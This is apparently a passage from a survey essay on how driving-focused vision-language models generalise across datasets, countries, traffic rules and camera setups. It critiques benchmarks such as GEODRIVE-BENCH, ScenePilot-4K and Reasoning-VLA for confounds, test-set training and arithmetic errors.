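Two experienced drivers answered each question independently, and a third person settled disagreements. The object and decision tasks cover all three sources and would allow a fairly clean comparison of the sources, but the published tables give results by model, task and level of risk, not by source. Questions about scene conditions come only from BDD100K. They make up two of the six tasks, and the average weights the tasks equally, so at least a third of every model's overall score depends on that dataset.

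Some comparisons between tasks hold the data source constant. GPT-4.1 scored 92.54 on weather and lighting but 46.44 on special circumstances such as roadworks or an accident. Both tasks use BDD100K and the same scoring rule, under which one wrong selection loses all the points, so the 46-point gap cannot come from a change of dataset. GPT-4.1 also scored 67.48 on identifying the most important object, but that task draws on all three datasets, so the difference between this score and either of the others could reflect the data source as well as the task.

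Drive-P2D also contains evidence that nearly identical scenes, as well as varied ones, can expose weaknesses. Tang and colleagues assembled about 60 pairs of such scenes and asked for the best driving action in each. LLaVA-7B was right on 44.64% of the single images but never on both images of a pair, whereas independent successes would have given about 20%. It probably gave the same answer to both images even when a small difference called for different actions. LLaVA-72B was right on 48.21% of single images and on both images in 21.43% of pairs, close to the 23% expected if its successes were independent. Adding scenes from a fourth dataset might not have revealed this difference between the two models.

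It is also unsafe to assume which scenes will be hard. GPT-4.1's overall score was 71.82 on high-risk scenes, compared with 64.84 on all scenes, and its score for choosing the best action rose from 56.95 to 71.75. LLaVA-7B's score for the same task fell from 41.40 to 21.37. Braking is presumably the right answer more often in dangerous scenes, which would favour a cautious model whether or not it had identified the danger.

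### The same models on different question sets

Another way to test how far a result generalises is to run the same models on several existing benchmarks. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) ran five models on four question sets. DrivingVQA has multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests. NuScenes-QA-mini requires free-form answers, which GPT-4 marks. STRIDE-QA requires numerical estimates, and counts distances as correct within 25% of the true value and headings within 10 degrees. Open Spatial Reasoning has 50 multiple-choice questions about three-dimensional layout.

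| Model | DrivingVQA | NuScenes-QA-mini | STRIDE-QA | Open Spatial Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | 42.1% | 18.1% | 42.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2% | 38.0% | 13.1% | 42.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8% | 44.5% | 11.7% | 40.0% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4% | 35.3% | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 45.5% | 50.0% | 9.5% | 28.9% |

Alpamayo-1.5 ranks last on DrivingVQA and first on NuScenes-QA-mini. Each of these sets has at least 1,000 questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The set with 50 questions has margins of error of up to 14 points, so its results are weak evidence. DriveFusionQA, the model made specifically for driving questions, ranks last on the other three sets.

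The effect of a damaged image also depends on the question set. Artificial glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on NuScenes-QA-mini from 42.1% to 29.5%, but its accuracy on DrivingVQA went from 55.8% to 56.4%. Anyone who had tested only on DrivingVQA's theory questions would have concluded that glare does no harm. Those questions have two to four options, so random guessing would score between 25% and 50%, and many may depend more on knowing the rules than on seeing the image clearly.

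The 13-model comparison in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* hints at why rankings change. The Qwen team was dissatisfied with many driving benchmarks because of reference answers that nobody could infer from the image, scores based on textual similarity, which reward familiar wording, and questions that were either too vague or too detailed, such as those asking for the exact number of pedestrians. It chose five public benchmarks that use multiple choice or a language model as judge: LingoQA, VLADBench, Ego3D-Bench, SURDS and WaymoQA.

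The order of the models differs a lot even among these benchmarks. MiMo-Embodied scores higher than Qwen3.5-4B on LingoQA (72.0 to 70.4) but lower on VLADBench (50.3 to 65.4). Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between LingoQA and VLADBench is only about 0.19, although LingoQA is one of VLADBench's image sources. The correlation between VLADBench and SURDS, a test of spatial reasoning, is about 0.74. LingoQA takes free-form answers, whereas VLADBench and SURDS mostly have fixed choices, so the form of the answer may matter more here than the source of the images. Alpamayo-1.5, an extreme example, scored 64.0 on LingoQA and 9.1 on VLADBench, and in one published case it replied with an object reference in DriveLM's style instead of choosing an option. Leaving it out raises the correlation between LingoQA and VLADBench only to about 0.29.

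The Qwen team's own driving model gained most on benchmarks whose training portions it had learned from:

| Benchmark | Training portion used | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen-Drive-1.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURDS | yes | 52.95 | 66.13 | +13.18 |
| LingoQA | yes | 70.40 | 77.80 | +7.40 |
| WaymoQA | yes | 67.10 | 74.47 | +7.37 |
| VLADBench | no | 65.38 | 66.52 | +1.14 |
| Ego3D-Bench, accuracy | no | 62.82 | 60.98 | −1.84 |

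The training data included several of VLADBench's image sources, such as nuScenes, CODA and DRAMA, so familiar image sources seem to have helped little when the questions were unfamiliar. Two results point the other way. The model's distance error on Ego3D-Bench fell by 41%, and its score on the team's own test of driving decisions in Chinese cities rose from 59 to 71, although the team reports having no comparable training data. Training on some datasets and testing on others is a more direct test of generalisation.

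### Differences within a single source

Results can vary just as widely between tasks when all the images come from one dataset. Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, tested more than 25 general-purpose VLMs on short sequences of images. Their software, VENUSS, supports several driving datasets, but the published results all come from CoVLA. Each sequence comes with seven questions, including whether the car is moving, whether it is accelerating and whether there is a traffic light.

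The best model, Qwen-VL-Max, got 57% right on average. The researchers also report F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine how many of the actual cases a model finds with how often the cases it identifies are correct. The models scored between 0.61 and 0.90 for traffic lights, and between 0.07 and 0.25 for acceleration. People also found acceleration hard, scoring between 0.27 and 0.40. Some of the difficulty may come from the reference answers, which Brusnicki and colleagues derived from written captions rather than the car's sensors.

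How the images are presented also affects the scores. With one second between frames, accuracy was 59.2%, against 50.7% with a fifth of a second, probably because frames taken so close together are nearly identical. People did better with animations, getting 62–65% right. Two of the three people who saw the same collages of still images as the models got 54% and 57%, no better than the best model. (The third person's results are identical in every column to those of someone who saw animations, which looks like a copying error.)

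GPT-4o scored 42%, 13 points below the smaller GPT-4o-mini, because it often chose "none of the above". Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to answer more than 90% of the time, so the researchers excluded it. A carmaker could not use a model that won't answer, but a refusal is not evidence of whether the model recognised the scene. All these differences arose on recordings from one dataset, so the similarly wide spread of scores on VLADBench may not be due to its 12 sources.

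## Comparisons across countries

The correct answer to a driving question can depend on the country, even when the picture looks much the same. One example is turning at a red light into the nearest lane, which means turning right in the United States and left in the United Kingdom. Most of the United States allows this after a full stop unless a sign forbids it, and mainland China generally allows it too. Singapore allows it only where a sign permits it, while drivers in the UK and Japan must wait for a green light or arrow. A model could recognise everything in the picture and still answer wrongly because it applied another country's rule.

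A model that learned road signs mostly from American streets may also mistake a Japanese stop sign for a give-way sign. Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing downwards. In the United States, the UK, China, Singapore and India, the stop sign is a red octagon, and a downward-pointing white triangle with a red border means give way.

GEODRIVE-BENCH, by Ma and colleagues, tests this kind of knowledge with 5,053 multiple-choice questions on scenes from those six countries. The questions never name the country, so the model has to work it out from clues such as number plates and lettering.

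### How the questions were made

The images come from one dataset per country: Waymo's for the United States, nuScenes for Singapore, LingoQA for the UK, CoVLA for Japan, ONCE for China and IDD for India. Ma and colleagues defined 13 traffic situations where laws, enforcement or road layout differ between countries, such as turning on red, bus lanes and box junctions. They also compiled a handbook of each country's rules.

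An object detector searched the recordings for frames containing relevant objects, such as a traffic light and a crossing. A large VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, then selected the best matches. Unlike the models under test, it was given the country and the rule. It also wrote a structured description of each scene, from which the team generated about 17,000 questions. The wrong options were meant to include answers that would be right in other countries.

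Next, a filter removed questions with the same answer in all six countries. A VLM kept the scene and the question fixed and swapped in the equivalent rule from each of the other five countries in turn. A question stayed only if at least one swap changed the correct option. This filter and some basic quality checks left 5,873 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the reference answers, using instructions that the team had refined until the model agreed with human experts on 91% of a sample. It marked 11% of the answers as incorrect. People reviewed the borderline cases, and 5,053 questions remained.

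The filter is a good idea, but it keeps a question even if the answer differs in only one country. A question about a British street can stay in when the answer is the same in Britain and America and differs only in Japan. A model that applies one familiar rule everywhere can therefore still get many questions right.

The handbook, which draws partly on Wikipedia, also contradicts itself on India. One part says that turning left at a red light is banned by default, and another says that drivers may generally do it. If any questions about India depend on this rule, a model could lose points for an answer that one part of the handbook supports.

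### The gap between American and Japanese questions

Ma and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows each model's accuracy on the perception questions, and the last column shows its accuracy on all questions. With four options, guessing would score 25%.

| Model | US | India | UK | Singapore | China | Japan | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
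| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.0% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 79.0% | 74.7% | 16.4% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.4% | 85.9% | 85.0% | 72.0% | 65.8% | 15.6% | 58.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.4% | 87.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% | 75.3% | 17.6% | 61.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 91.9% | 82.4% | 77.1% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 31.9% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 81.7% | 72.7% | 33.6% | 51.6% | 43.2% | 22.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 71.1% | 88.3% | 39.5% | 60.2% | 48.4% | 46.9% | 60.1% |
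| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 64.5% | 63.9% | 4.3% | 37.6% | 24.7% | 2.0% | 42.2% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is almost perfect on American perception questions but does worse than guessing on Japanese ones, a gap that its overall score of 57.9% does not show. The countries differ in what the model has to know as well as in how their streets look, because the Indian questions are mostly about pedestrians and overtaking and the Japanese ones are mostly about road signs. Unfamiliar-looking streets do not fully explain the gap, since every model gets its highest or second-highest score on India, which has auto-rickshaws and dense mixed traffic.

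The figures are enough to calculate the results that narrower and broader perception tests would have produced. The published percentages imply that Japan accounts for 495 of the 1,526 perception questions, and each of the other countries for between 186 and 253.

| Perception test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US only | 97.0% | 91.9% | 71.1% |
| US and Singapore, weighted equally | 88.0% | 84.1% | 65.7% |
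| Six countries, weighted equally | 73.7% | 73.4% | 59.1% |
| Six countries, every question weighted equally | 63.0% | 65.4% | 56.2% |

A US-only test would have overstated Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy across the six countries by 23 or 34 points, depending on how the countries are weighted. A test with the same two countries as nuScenes would have done only a little better. The order of the top two models also changes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B leads by 5 points on the American questions, but InternVL3.5-8B leads by about 2 when every question counts equally, because it got some 77 more Japanese questions right. This is the clearest case so far of a narrow benchmark concealing a weakness, although the weakness appears only on one country's questions.

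### Whether the models lack the rule or misread the image

A low score in Japan could mean that the models cannot make out the sign or that they don't know what it means. To find out which, Ma and colleagues added the relevant rule to the prompt, with the country's name removed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on Japanese perception questions rose from 16.4% to 82.4%, and InternVL3-8B's from 17.6% to 95.8%. The images were the same, so they must have been legible enough for the models to make out the signs.

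The prompt with the rule also told the model to reason in steps, but this reasoning did not help by itself. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 18.6% on the same questions when it had to identify the country, recall the rule and reason from there without being given the rule. Free reasoning lowered the overall score of five of the seven models. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 58.8% to 50.5% overall, and from 63.1% to 35.8% on British planning questions. A model that recalls the wrong rule presumably reasons to the wrong answer.

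A rule can also make a question easier without any reference to the image. Blind tests on four of the models show how much:

| Model | Image only | Neither | Image and rule | Rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 77.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1% | 45.5% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8% | 47.2% | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.2% | 40.5% | 57.1% | 57.3% |

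All four models did better with the rule and no image than with the image and no rule. Each question was written from the rule supplied with it, so the rule can come close to stating the answer. The jump to 82.4% shows that missing knowledge was the obstacle, but it probably overstates how well the model could find and apply a rule on its own.

InternVL3-8B scores 48.5% when given neither the image nor the rule, nearly twice the score expected from guessing. Ma and colleagues attribute such scores partly to models defaulting to cautious answers, since slowing down or giving way is often right. The filter may also contribute, because it lets through questions whose answer is the same in most countries. Guessable answers could account for part of the gap between countries, but Ma and colleagues do not publish the blind scores by country needed to check this.

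Ma and colleagues also gave the models a wrong rule, taken from another section of the same country's handbook. InternVL3-8B's perception score fell from 88.3% with the right rule to 62.7% with the wrong one. Its score with no rule works out at 62.6% for direct answers and about 58% for step-by-step ones, so the irrelevant rule seems to have neither helped nor harmed the model on these questions. Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models rely on whatever rule they receive.

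The researchers sorted about 500 wrong answers by cause. In 84% of the sampled errors in Japan and 77% of those in India, InternVL3-8B apparently understood the scene but applied the wrong local rule. In one example, it had to say which sign warns of a school in the country shown. It recognised Japan, the UK, India and China from clues such as Japanese text and Chinese number plates, but chose a yellow diamond for all four, which is correct only in Japan. The sorting relied on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their answers, but it is consistent with the results of supplying the rule.

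### One confusion or many

Although the Japanese perception score is based on 495 questions, it may come largely from a single mistake. Five of the seven models scored below 25%, which random guessing would hardly ever produce over so many questions, so they must have chosen particular wrong answers more often than chance. Ma and colleagues give the triangular stop sign as an example of a cue that models see and misinterpret, but they do not publish how many questions concern it. If most of them do, the score mainly measures how models interpret that sign and is only weak evidence about Japanese roads in general.

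Results on the other tasks support this reading. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher on Japanese planning questions (77.5%) than on American ones (67.0%). Over all four tasks, it got about 69% right in the United States and 34% in Japan, a gap of 35 points. Leaving out perception reduces the gap to 11 points (60% against 49%), which is still substantial but much smaller than the gap between 97.0% and 16.4%.

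Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, trained sign classifiers on synthetic images and found that they generalised poorly to pictogram designs missing from their training data. Austrian and German signs differ far less than Japanese and American ones. However, those classifiers learned only from their training images, whereas a VLM's training data may include web text about Japanese signs.

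Since each country has its own dataset, the cameras and the choice of scenes could also explain some of the gaps. The effect of supplying the rule largely excludes the camera as the cause for the Japanese perception questions, but not for the Chinese ones. In China, supplying the rule lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's perception score from 74.7% to 64.7%, so something other than a missing rule must explain why the model did worse there than in the United States. The cause could be the images, the questions or errors in the reference answers.

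Ma and colleagues left out closed commercial models because they wanted models they could retrain. Their results therefore describe fairly small open models, and larger ones may well recognise a Japanese stop sign. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver’s License?*, included commercial models among the 15 they tested on IDKB, a benchmark made from driving handbooks and licence tests from various countries. The commercial models were comparatively good at multiple-choice questions on driving techniques and defensive driving, where most open models did poorly. On questions with free-form answers, models scored higher on signs and signals than on laws and regulations. Models evidently have no general weakness on signs, which makes a confusion specific to Japan more plausible.

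### DriveOPD and its test questions

Ma and colleagues also tried to teach the missing rules. Their method, DriveOPD, uses two copies of the same model. The teacher receives the image, the question and the country's handbook, while the student receives only the image and the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its word probabilities towards those of the teacher by minimising

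*L* = E[ KL( π(· | *x*, *q*, *r*) ‖ π(· | *x*, *q*) ) ]

Here *x* is the image, *q* the question, *r* the handbook, and π the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the teacher and student assign the same probabilities and grows the more they differ. E is the average over the training questions. The teacher stays fixed, and training does not use the reference answers.

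With no rule in the prompt, overall accuracy rose after training from 57.9% to 75.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 61.0% to 77.3% for InternVL3-8B. Overall accuracy also varied less across the six countries, with the standard deviation for Qwen2.5-VL-7B falling from 12.0 to 4.5 points.

However, the student was trained on all of GEODRIVE-BENCH, including the 5,053 questions and images later used to test it. Ma and colleagues state this openly and argue that it is not label leakage in the usual sense, since the student never sees the reference answers. But it does learn from a teacher that has the handbook and answers the same questions, often correctly. The scores therefore show that a model can absorb the teacher's answers, but not that it would recognise a stop sign in a new Japanese street, let alone cope with a seventh country. Holding back some of the questions would have tested the model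 on new scenes from the same countries, and leaving one country out of training would have come closer to testing it on an unfamiliar country.

The gains also suggest that the model learned something narrow. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's Japanese perception score rose from 16.4% to 97.2%. This accounts for about 44% of its overall improvement, although those questions make up only a tenth of the benchmark. On the "region" questions, which test facts about the country shown, its score for Japan rose only from 26.7% to 28.1%. The trained InternVL3-8B improved more on them, from 27.1% to 48.6%.

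### Training in one region and testing in others

For *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,847 hours of driving videos from YouTube and Bilibili, covering 63 countries and regions and 1,210 cities. Because the videos come from so many uploaders, no country's footage depends on one type of camera. They labelled the videos automatically, using a VLM to describe the weather, the road and the level of risk, a detector to find the road users, and a third model to estimate the car's path from the video.

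Wang and colleagues trained a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 200,000 examples from China and tested it on 100,000 from each of four other regions. They also trained a version only on data from countries that drive on the right and tested it on data from countries that drive on the left. The first row of the table shows a version trained and tested on a mixture of all regions. All scores run from 0 to 100, and the overall score gives planning the largest weight, 40%.

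| Training data | Test data | Scene description and risk | Positions of road users | Planning | Driving action | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | All regions | 89.2 | 74.5 | 51.2 | 29.5 | 65.4 |
| China | Europe | 87.4 | 73.9 | 57.6 | 12.7 | 67.5 |
| China | Japan and Korea | 86.0 | 73.7 | 57.4 | 12.8 | 67.2 |
| China | United States | 87.3 | 74.6 | 59.7 | 11.7 | 68.5 |
| China | Other countries | 85.4 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 12.7 | 70.3 |
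| Right-hand traffic | Left-hand traffic | 89.2 | 75.1 | 58.5 | 11.0 | 68.6 |

Driving action, which is part of the planning score, measures how often the model correctly predicts what the car does next, such as braking or turning left. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning suffers most from a change of region. The driving action scores support this conclusion, but the overall planning score does not. It is higher in every unfamiliar region than in the mixed test, because the predicted paths were closer to the real ones.

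The test sets probably differ in difficulty, since leaving regions out of training is unlikely to make a model better at planning there. Wang and colleagues define robustness as a small drop in performance from a test in regions the model was trained on, but they do not report how the model trained on data from China performs in China, so readers cannot calculate the generalisation gap.

Even the fall in the driving action score, from 29.5 to about 12, is hard to attribute to geography. A score of 12 is close to what guessing would give, which is 17% with six possible actions, or 11% if the model has to get both a speed and a direction right. Two versions of another driving model, ReasonDrive-7B, scored only 10.5 and 11.1 after training on data from all regions, so a model can evidently fail at this task without any change of country.

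The other columns show little sign that models do worse abroad, but they test different things from GEODRIVE-BENCH. The weather, the number of lanes and the distance to a lorry do not depend on national law. The test of left-hand traffic is also easier than it sounds, because the car in the video is already on the correct side of the road and a three-second path seldom requires the model to choose a side.

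Results on both benchmarks indicate that a model's ability to describe a scene survives a change of country better than its knowledge of what to do there. The evidence from GEODRIVE-BENCH is the effect of supplying the rule. In ScenePilot-4K, scene descriptions stay steady while predictions of driving actions are poor, which is much weaker evidence for the reasons above. On both benchmarks, the overall score also hides a severe weakness in the models. In ScenePilot-4K it rises while accuracy on driving actions falls by more than half.

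### Driving on the other side of the road

Studies of driving models that are not VLMs also offer some evidence about the effect of changing country. *CityGen* (2026) proposes training on all the Singapore scenes in nuScenes and testing on all the Boston ones. This split changes the country and the side of the road that traffic drives on, but keeps the same cameras.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a test in the opposite direction, using SparseDrive, a camera-based planner, trained only on data from Boston. Its average distance from the human driver's path was 0.61 m in Boston and between 1.06 m and 1.32 m in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in the Singapore districts.

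Unfamiliar streets might explain these increases, since only the Boston test scenes overlap with the training streets. A different camera cannot explain them. Local conditions also matter a good deal, because the collision rate in Queenstown was a fifth of that in Holland Village, another Singapore district with the same traffic rules.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) gives an example of a failure that clearly comes from the traffic rules. A policy trained in Singapore controlled four vehicles in a simulation of Boston. It kept to the left, and one vehicle drove into oncoming traffic and hit another head-on. Three of the four vehicles crashed and none reached its goal. This single example does not show how often such crashes happen.

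*TerraZero* (2026) reports the opposite result. A policy trained only on maps of American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, compared with 0.748 for one whose training included Singapore. The policy learned in simulation, where it was rewarded for making progress along whatever road it was on, and the researchers infer that it follows the local lanes instead of a fixed habit of keeping right. Leaving a country out of training is therefore not always harmful, at least when the road layout shows where to drive, but the policy could not work out from lane markings whether it may turn on red.

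## Tests on datasets left out of training

A more direct test of how a model handles unfamiliar recordings is to keep whole datasets out of its training. Researchers train one copy of a model on, say, Waymo's and KITTI's recordings and test it on nuScenes. They then train a second copy with nuScenes included and repeat the test. The generalisation gap on nuScenes is

*gap* = *E*(trained without nuScenes) − *E*(trained with nuScenes)

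where *E* is the error on the nuScenes test items. Both errors come from the same items, so their difficulty cancels out. It does not cancel when researchers compare one model's scores on two datasets, as Torralba and Efros did.

Testing on a dataset left out of training is closer to the claim of zero-shot generalisation than testing on a split of one dataset. With a random split, the training and test images share streets, cameras and labelling habits. Holding out a city, as Löwens and colleagues did with Pittsburgh on NAVSIM, changes the streets but keeps the cameras. Holding out a dataset can change all three at once, but then nobody can tell which of them caused the gap in performance. Some held-out datasets are also not truly new, because they come from the same cities as the training data.

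### Four datasets for training, four for testing

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-VLA*, came close to this design. Their VLA, built on the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, learns from over 75,000 clips from eight public datasets. They describe their main results as generalisation, although that version was trained on all eight datasets and tested on new clips from each. For a stricter test, they trained a version only on NAVSIM, Waymo, KITTI and the Chinese dataset ONCE, and tested it on the other four. The table shows the average distance from the human driver's path.

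| Test dataset | Trained on all eight | Trained on the four others | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 0.23 m | 0.28 m | 22% |
| Argoverse 2 (US) | 0.19 m | 0.26 m | 37% |
| Mapillary | 0.49 m | 0.55 m | 12% |
| IDD (India) | 0.37 m | 0.46 m | 24% |

The gap in error between the versions trained on four datasets and on eight is 5 to 9 cm. A version trained on nuScenes alone had an error of 0.25 m on that dataset, only 3 cm lower than the version that had never trained on it. Part of the gap may come from the amount of training data rather than unfamiliarity, since four datasets contain fewer clips than eight.

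The IDD row shows why the second copy, trained on all eight datasets, matters. Even that copy had nearly twice the error on IDD that it had on KITTI (0.37 m against 0.20 m). Comparing the held-out IDD result with the KITTI result would therefore suggest that leaving IDD out of training added 26 cm of error, when it added 9 cm.

The four test datasets differ in how new they were to the model, though the task was the same throughout. IDD is the clearest example of new data, because none of the training data comes from India. nuScenes is much less new. Its cameras were new to the model, but it was filmed in Boston and Singapore, and the training data already covered both cities because NAVSIM's recordings come from nuPlan.

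A bigger reason for doubt is that the prompt includes the car's positions, speed and acceleration over the past three seconds, so the model can use the same shortcut as AD-MLP, the planner without cameras. A model that mostly continued the car's motion should also show a small gap, since the shortcut works on any road. Ruling that out would require a run without images.

The supplement that contains the held-out test also has at least one number that cannot be right. It lists a NAVSIM score of 91.7 for Reasoning-VLA, but NAVSIM's formula yields at most 91.1 from the component scores listed beside it.

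### New images and new questions together

In *UniDrive*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a model that describes the main risk in a scene and draws a box around it. The model combines five low-resolution video frames, which show movement, with one high-resolution frame, which shows small and distant objects. They trained it on 17,785 two-second clips from DRAMA, a dataset of risky situations, then tested it on nuScenes and BDD100K without further training. For nuScenes, they wrote their own questions. For BDD100K, the model had to find the most significant risk and was scored by average precision, which counts a box as correct if it overlaps the reference box by at least half.

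| Test | Video-LLaMA | UniDrive |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes: is an object present? | 71.3% | 76.9% |
| nuScenes: state of the traffic, such as the colour of a light | 78.5% | 82.3% |
| nuScenes: reasoning, such as why the car ahead is braking | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| BDD100K: pedestrians | 35.8 | 45.2 |
| BDD100K: cyclists | 30.1 | 41.5 |
| BDD100K: cars | 58.0 | 71.4 |

(The three nuScenes results for UniDrive average 74.3%, although the paper prints 75.3%.)

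UniDrive beats Video-LLaMA, a general video model from 2023, on unfamiliar data, as it also does on DRAMA. Gao and colleagues infer that UniDrive has learned transferable cues rather than patterns specific to one dataset. The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a model could lose 20 points in the move to nuScenes and still beat a weaker one. To measure the loss, they would have needed to compare UniDrive with a version of it trained on nuScenes or BDD100K, but they compare it only with Video-LLaMA.

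The nuScenes test changes the images, the cameras and the kind of question together, so it is zero-shot in both data and task. This makes the test demanding, but a wrong answer could come from any of the three changes. There is also no blind score (from answering without the images) or constant-answer score (from always giving the same answer) to compare with these results.

One comparison within DRAMA has a familiar baseline, clear daytime. UniDrive's boxes overlapped the reference boxes by 61.2% on average in clear daytime, 57.5% in rain and 56.1% at night. The actual drops may be slightly larger, because the daytime figure is the same as the one for the whole validation set, which includes the rain and night clips.

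### A change of cameras

A camera's lens and mounting height affect how a model should read an image. On a flat road, a point that appears *y* pixels below the horizon is at a distance of

*d* = *f h* / *y*

where *h* is the camera's height and *f* its focal length in pixels. Take a camera 1.5 m above the road. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a tyre touching the road 60 pixels below the horizon is 30 m away. With a focal length of 800 pixels, the same position in the image means 20 m. A model trained on one car may learn the first relation without ever representing *f* or *h*, and it will then misjudge distances on another car while still recognising every object.

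Azevedo, Sabatini and colleagues (2026) studied zero-shot transfer across embodiments (the sets of cameras on different cars) in *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs*. They trained a small VLM, Qwen3.5-2B, to write out a path as text, first on Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset alone, and then with NAVSIM and nuScenes-QA added. They also tried adding a training task in which the model predicted an overhead map of the surrounding vehicles. Another network supplied the correct maps, and the team could remove the map-making part of the model after training.

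The held-out data included KITScenes LongTail, a set of rare situations. The scores on both datasets below compare the model's path with paths that people have rated, but on different scales.

| Training datasets | Map task | Waymo test score | KITScenes validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | no | 7.87 | 3.90 |
| Waymo | yes | 7.90 | 4.64 |
| Waymo, NAVSIM, nuScenes-QA | no | 7.94 | 5.13 |
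| Waymo, NAVSIM, nuScenes-QA | yes | 7.90 | 4.84 |

The four versions score almost the same on Waymo's data, but on KITScenes the best scores 32% higher than the worst. A team that tested only on Waymo would have had little reason to prefer the version that transfers best. There was also little room for improvement on Waymo, where the human drivers' own paths score 8.13 on the validation data and the best version scored 8.12. These results are good evidence for testing on more than one source, and they come from a model whose training data are known.

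The map task raised the KITScenes score when the model was trained on one set of cameras, but lowered it slightly when the model was trained on several. Azevedo and colleagues suggest that varied training data and the map task teach the model some of the same things. They warn that techniques tested on a single dataset may stop helping when the training data is more diverse.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from cameras, because NAVSIM and nuScenes-QA also add new streets, new traffic and more examples. The map task improved the result by 0.74 points when the model was trained on Waymo alone. This gain is better evidence about spatial understanding because it involved no new images. Giving the model each camera's parameters, or randomly altering the training images, did not improve transfer to NVIDIA's Physical AI, another held-out dataset, unless the team combined it with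 the map task.

The results on Physical AI are another example of why comparing raw errors between datasets is misleading. A version trained on all three datasets with the map task had an average error of 2.32 m on Waymo's validation data and 1.78 m on Physical AI, which it had never trained on. The error is probably higher on Waymo because that dataset is a selection of difficult situations, not because the model is better on cars it doesn't know.

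Results on the KITScenes test set also limit what one can claim for diverse training. The version trained on Waymo and NAVSIM without the map task scored 4.62, against 4.61 for Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro. Azevedo and colleagues say their results show the need for specialised driving data, but only the version with the map task, which scored 5.15, is clearly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

The original Qwen3.5-2B answered 29.2% of nuScenes-QA questions correctly, but 11.1% after training on Waymo's paths and 7.0% after training on Waymo and NAVSIM. Adding nuScenes-QA to the training data raised the figure to 60.2%. More diverse planning data thus made the model worse at answering questions, so transfer to new tasks can worsen while transfer to new cameras improves. The drop may be partly because the model no longer gave the one-word answers that nuScenes-QA expects.

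### Geographic diversity and the amount of data

Since adding a dataset also adds examples, an experiment has to hold the number of examples constant to separate the two. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, did so with a driving world model, which is a model that predicts how a scene will develop. It isn't a VLM and receives no images. Its input is the position, speed, heading and type of up to 21 road users, including the car itself. From the first 30 moments of a recording, it predicts an internal summary of the next 20. The "surprise" is the mean squared difference between the predicted summary and the one the model computes from what actually happened:

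*s* = (1/*d*) ‖*z*(predicted) − *z*(actual)‖²

where *d* is the number of values in the summary. Jaiswal trained on nuPlan, on Argoverse 2 or on a mixture, and tested every version on 24,988 other Argoverse 2 scenarios.

| Training data | Scenarios | Surprise | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 63,000 | 0.273 | 3 |
| Mixture | 63,000 | 0.228 | 3 |
| Argoverse 2 | 200,000 | 0.264 | 1 |
| Mixture | 263,000 | 0.236 | 3 |

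With equal amounts of data, the mixture lowers surprise by 16.5%. But the mixture is a random sample from a pool that is about three-quarters Argoverse 2 training data, so about 48,000 of its 63,000 scenarios presumably come from the same dataset as the test. The first two rows therefore compare a model trained on data from the test's source with one that was not, and the first would be expected to do better.

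The third row is the fairer test of diversity, because both models had seen Argoverse 2 and the mixture did better with a third of the data. However, the result comes from a single run that became unstable after about 30 rounds of training, and Jaiswal advises caution with it. The two mixtures are better evidence about the effect of data volume. Quadrupling the data without changing the mix brought no improvement.

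Surprise is also an awkward measure for comparing models because each model computes it from its own internal summaries. A model whose summaries are all much alike will have low surprise scores on most inputs. VLM researchers can take from this experiment the practice of matching the amount of data. The 16.5% figure is not evidence about road signs, lighting or cameras, because none of these were in the model's input.

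### One set of weights for six benchmarks

A driving model's good scores on several benchmarks may come from different sets of weights. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes existing driving models with fully public data and code as specialists, because their developers either use a single benchmark or tune a separate set of weights for each. It cites DrivoR, the planner that Löwens and colleagues adapted to drive on memory, as an example. When developers tune separately for two benchmarks, high scores on both don't show how well either set of weights would handle the other benchmark's scenes.

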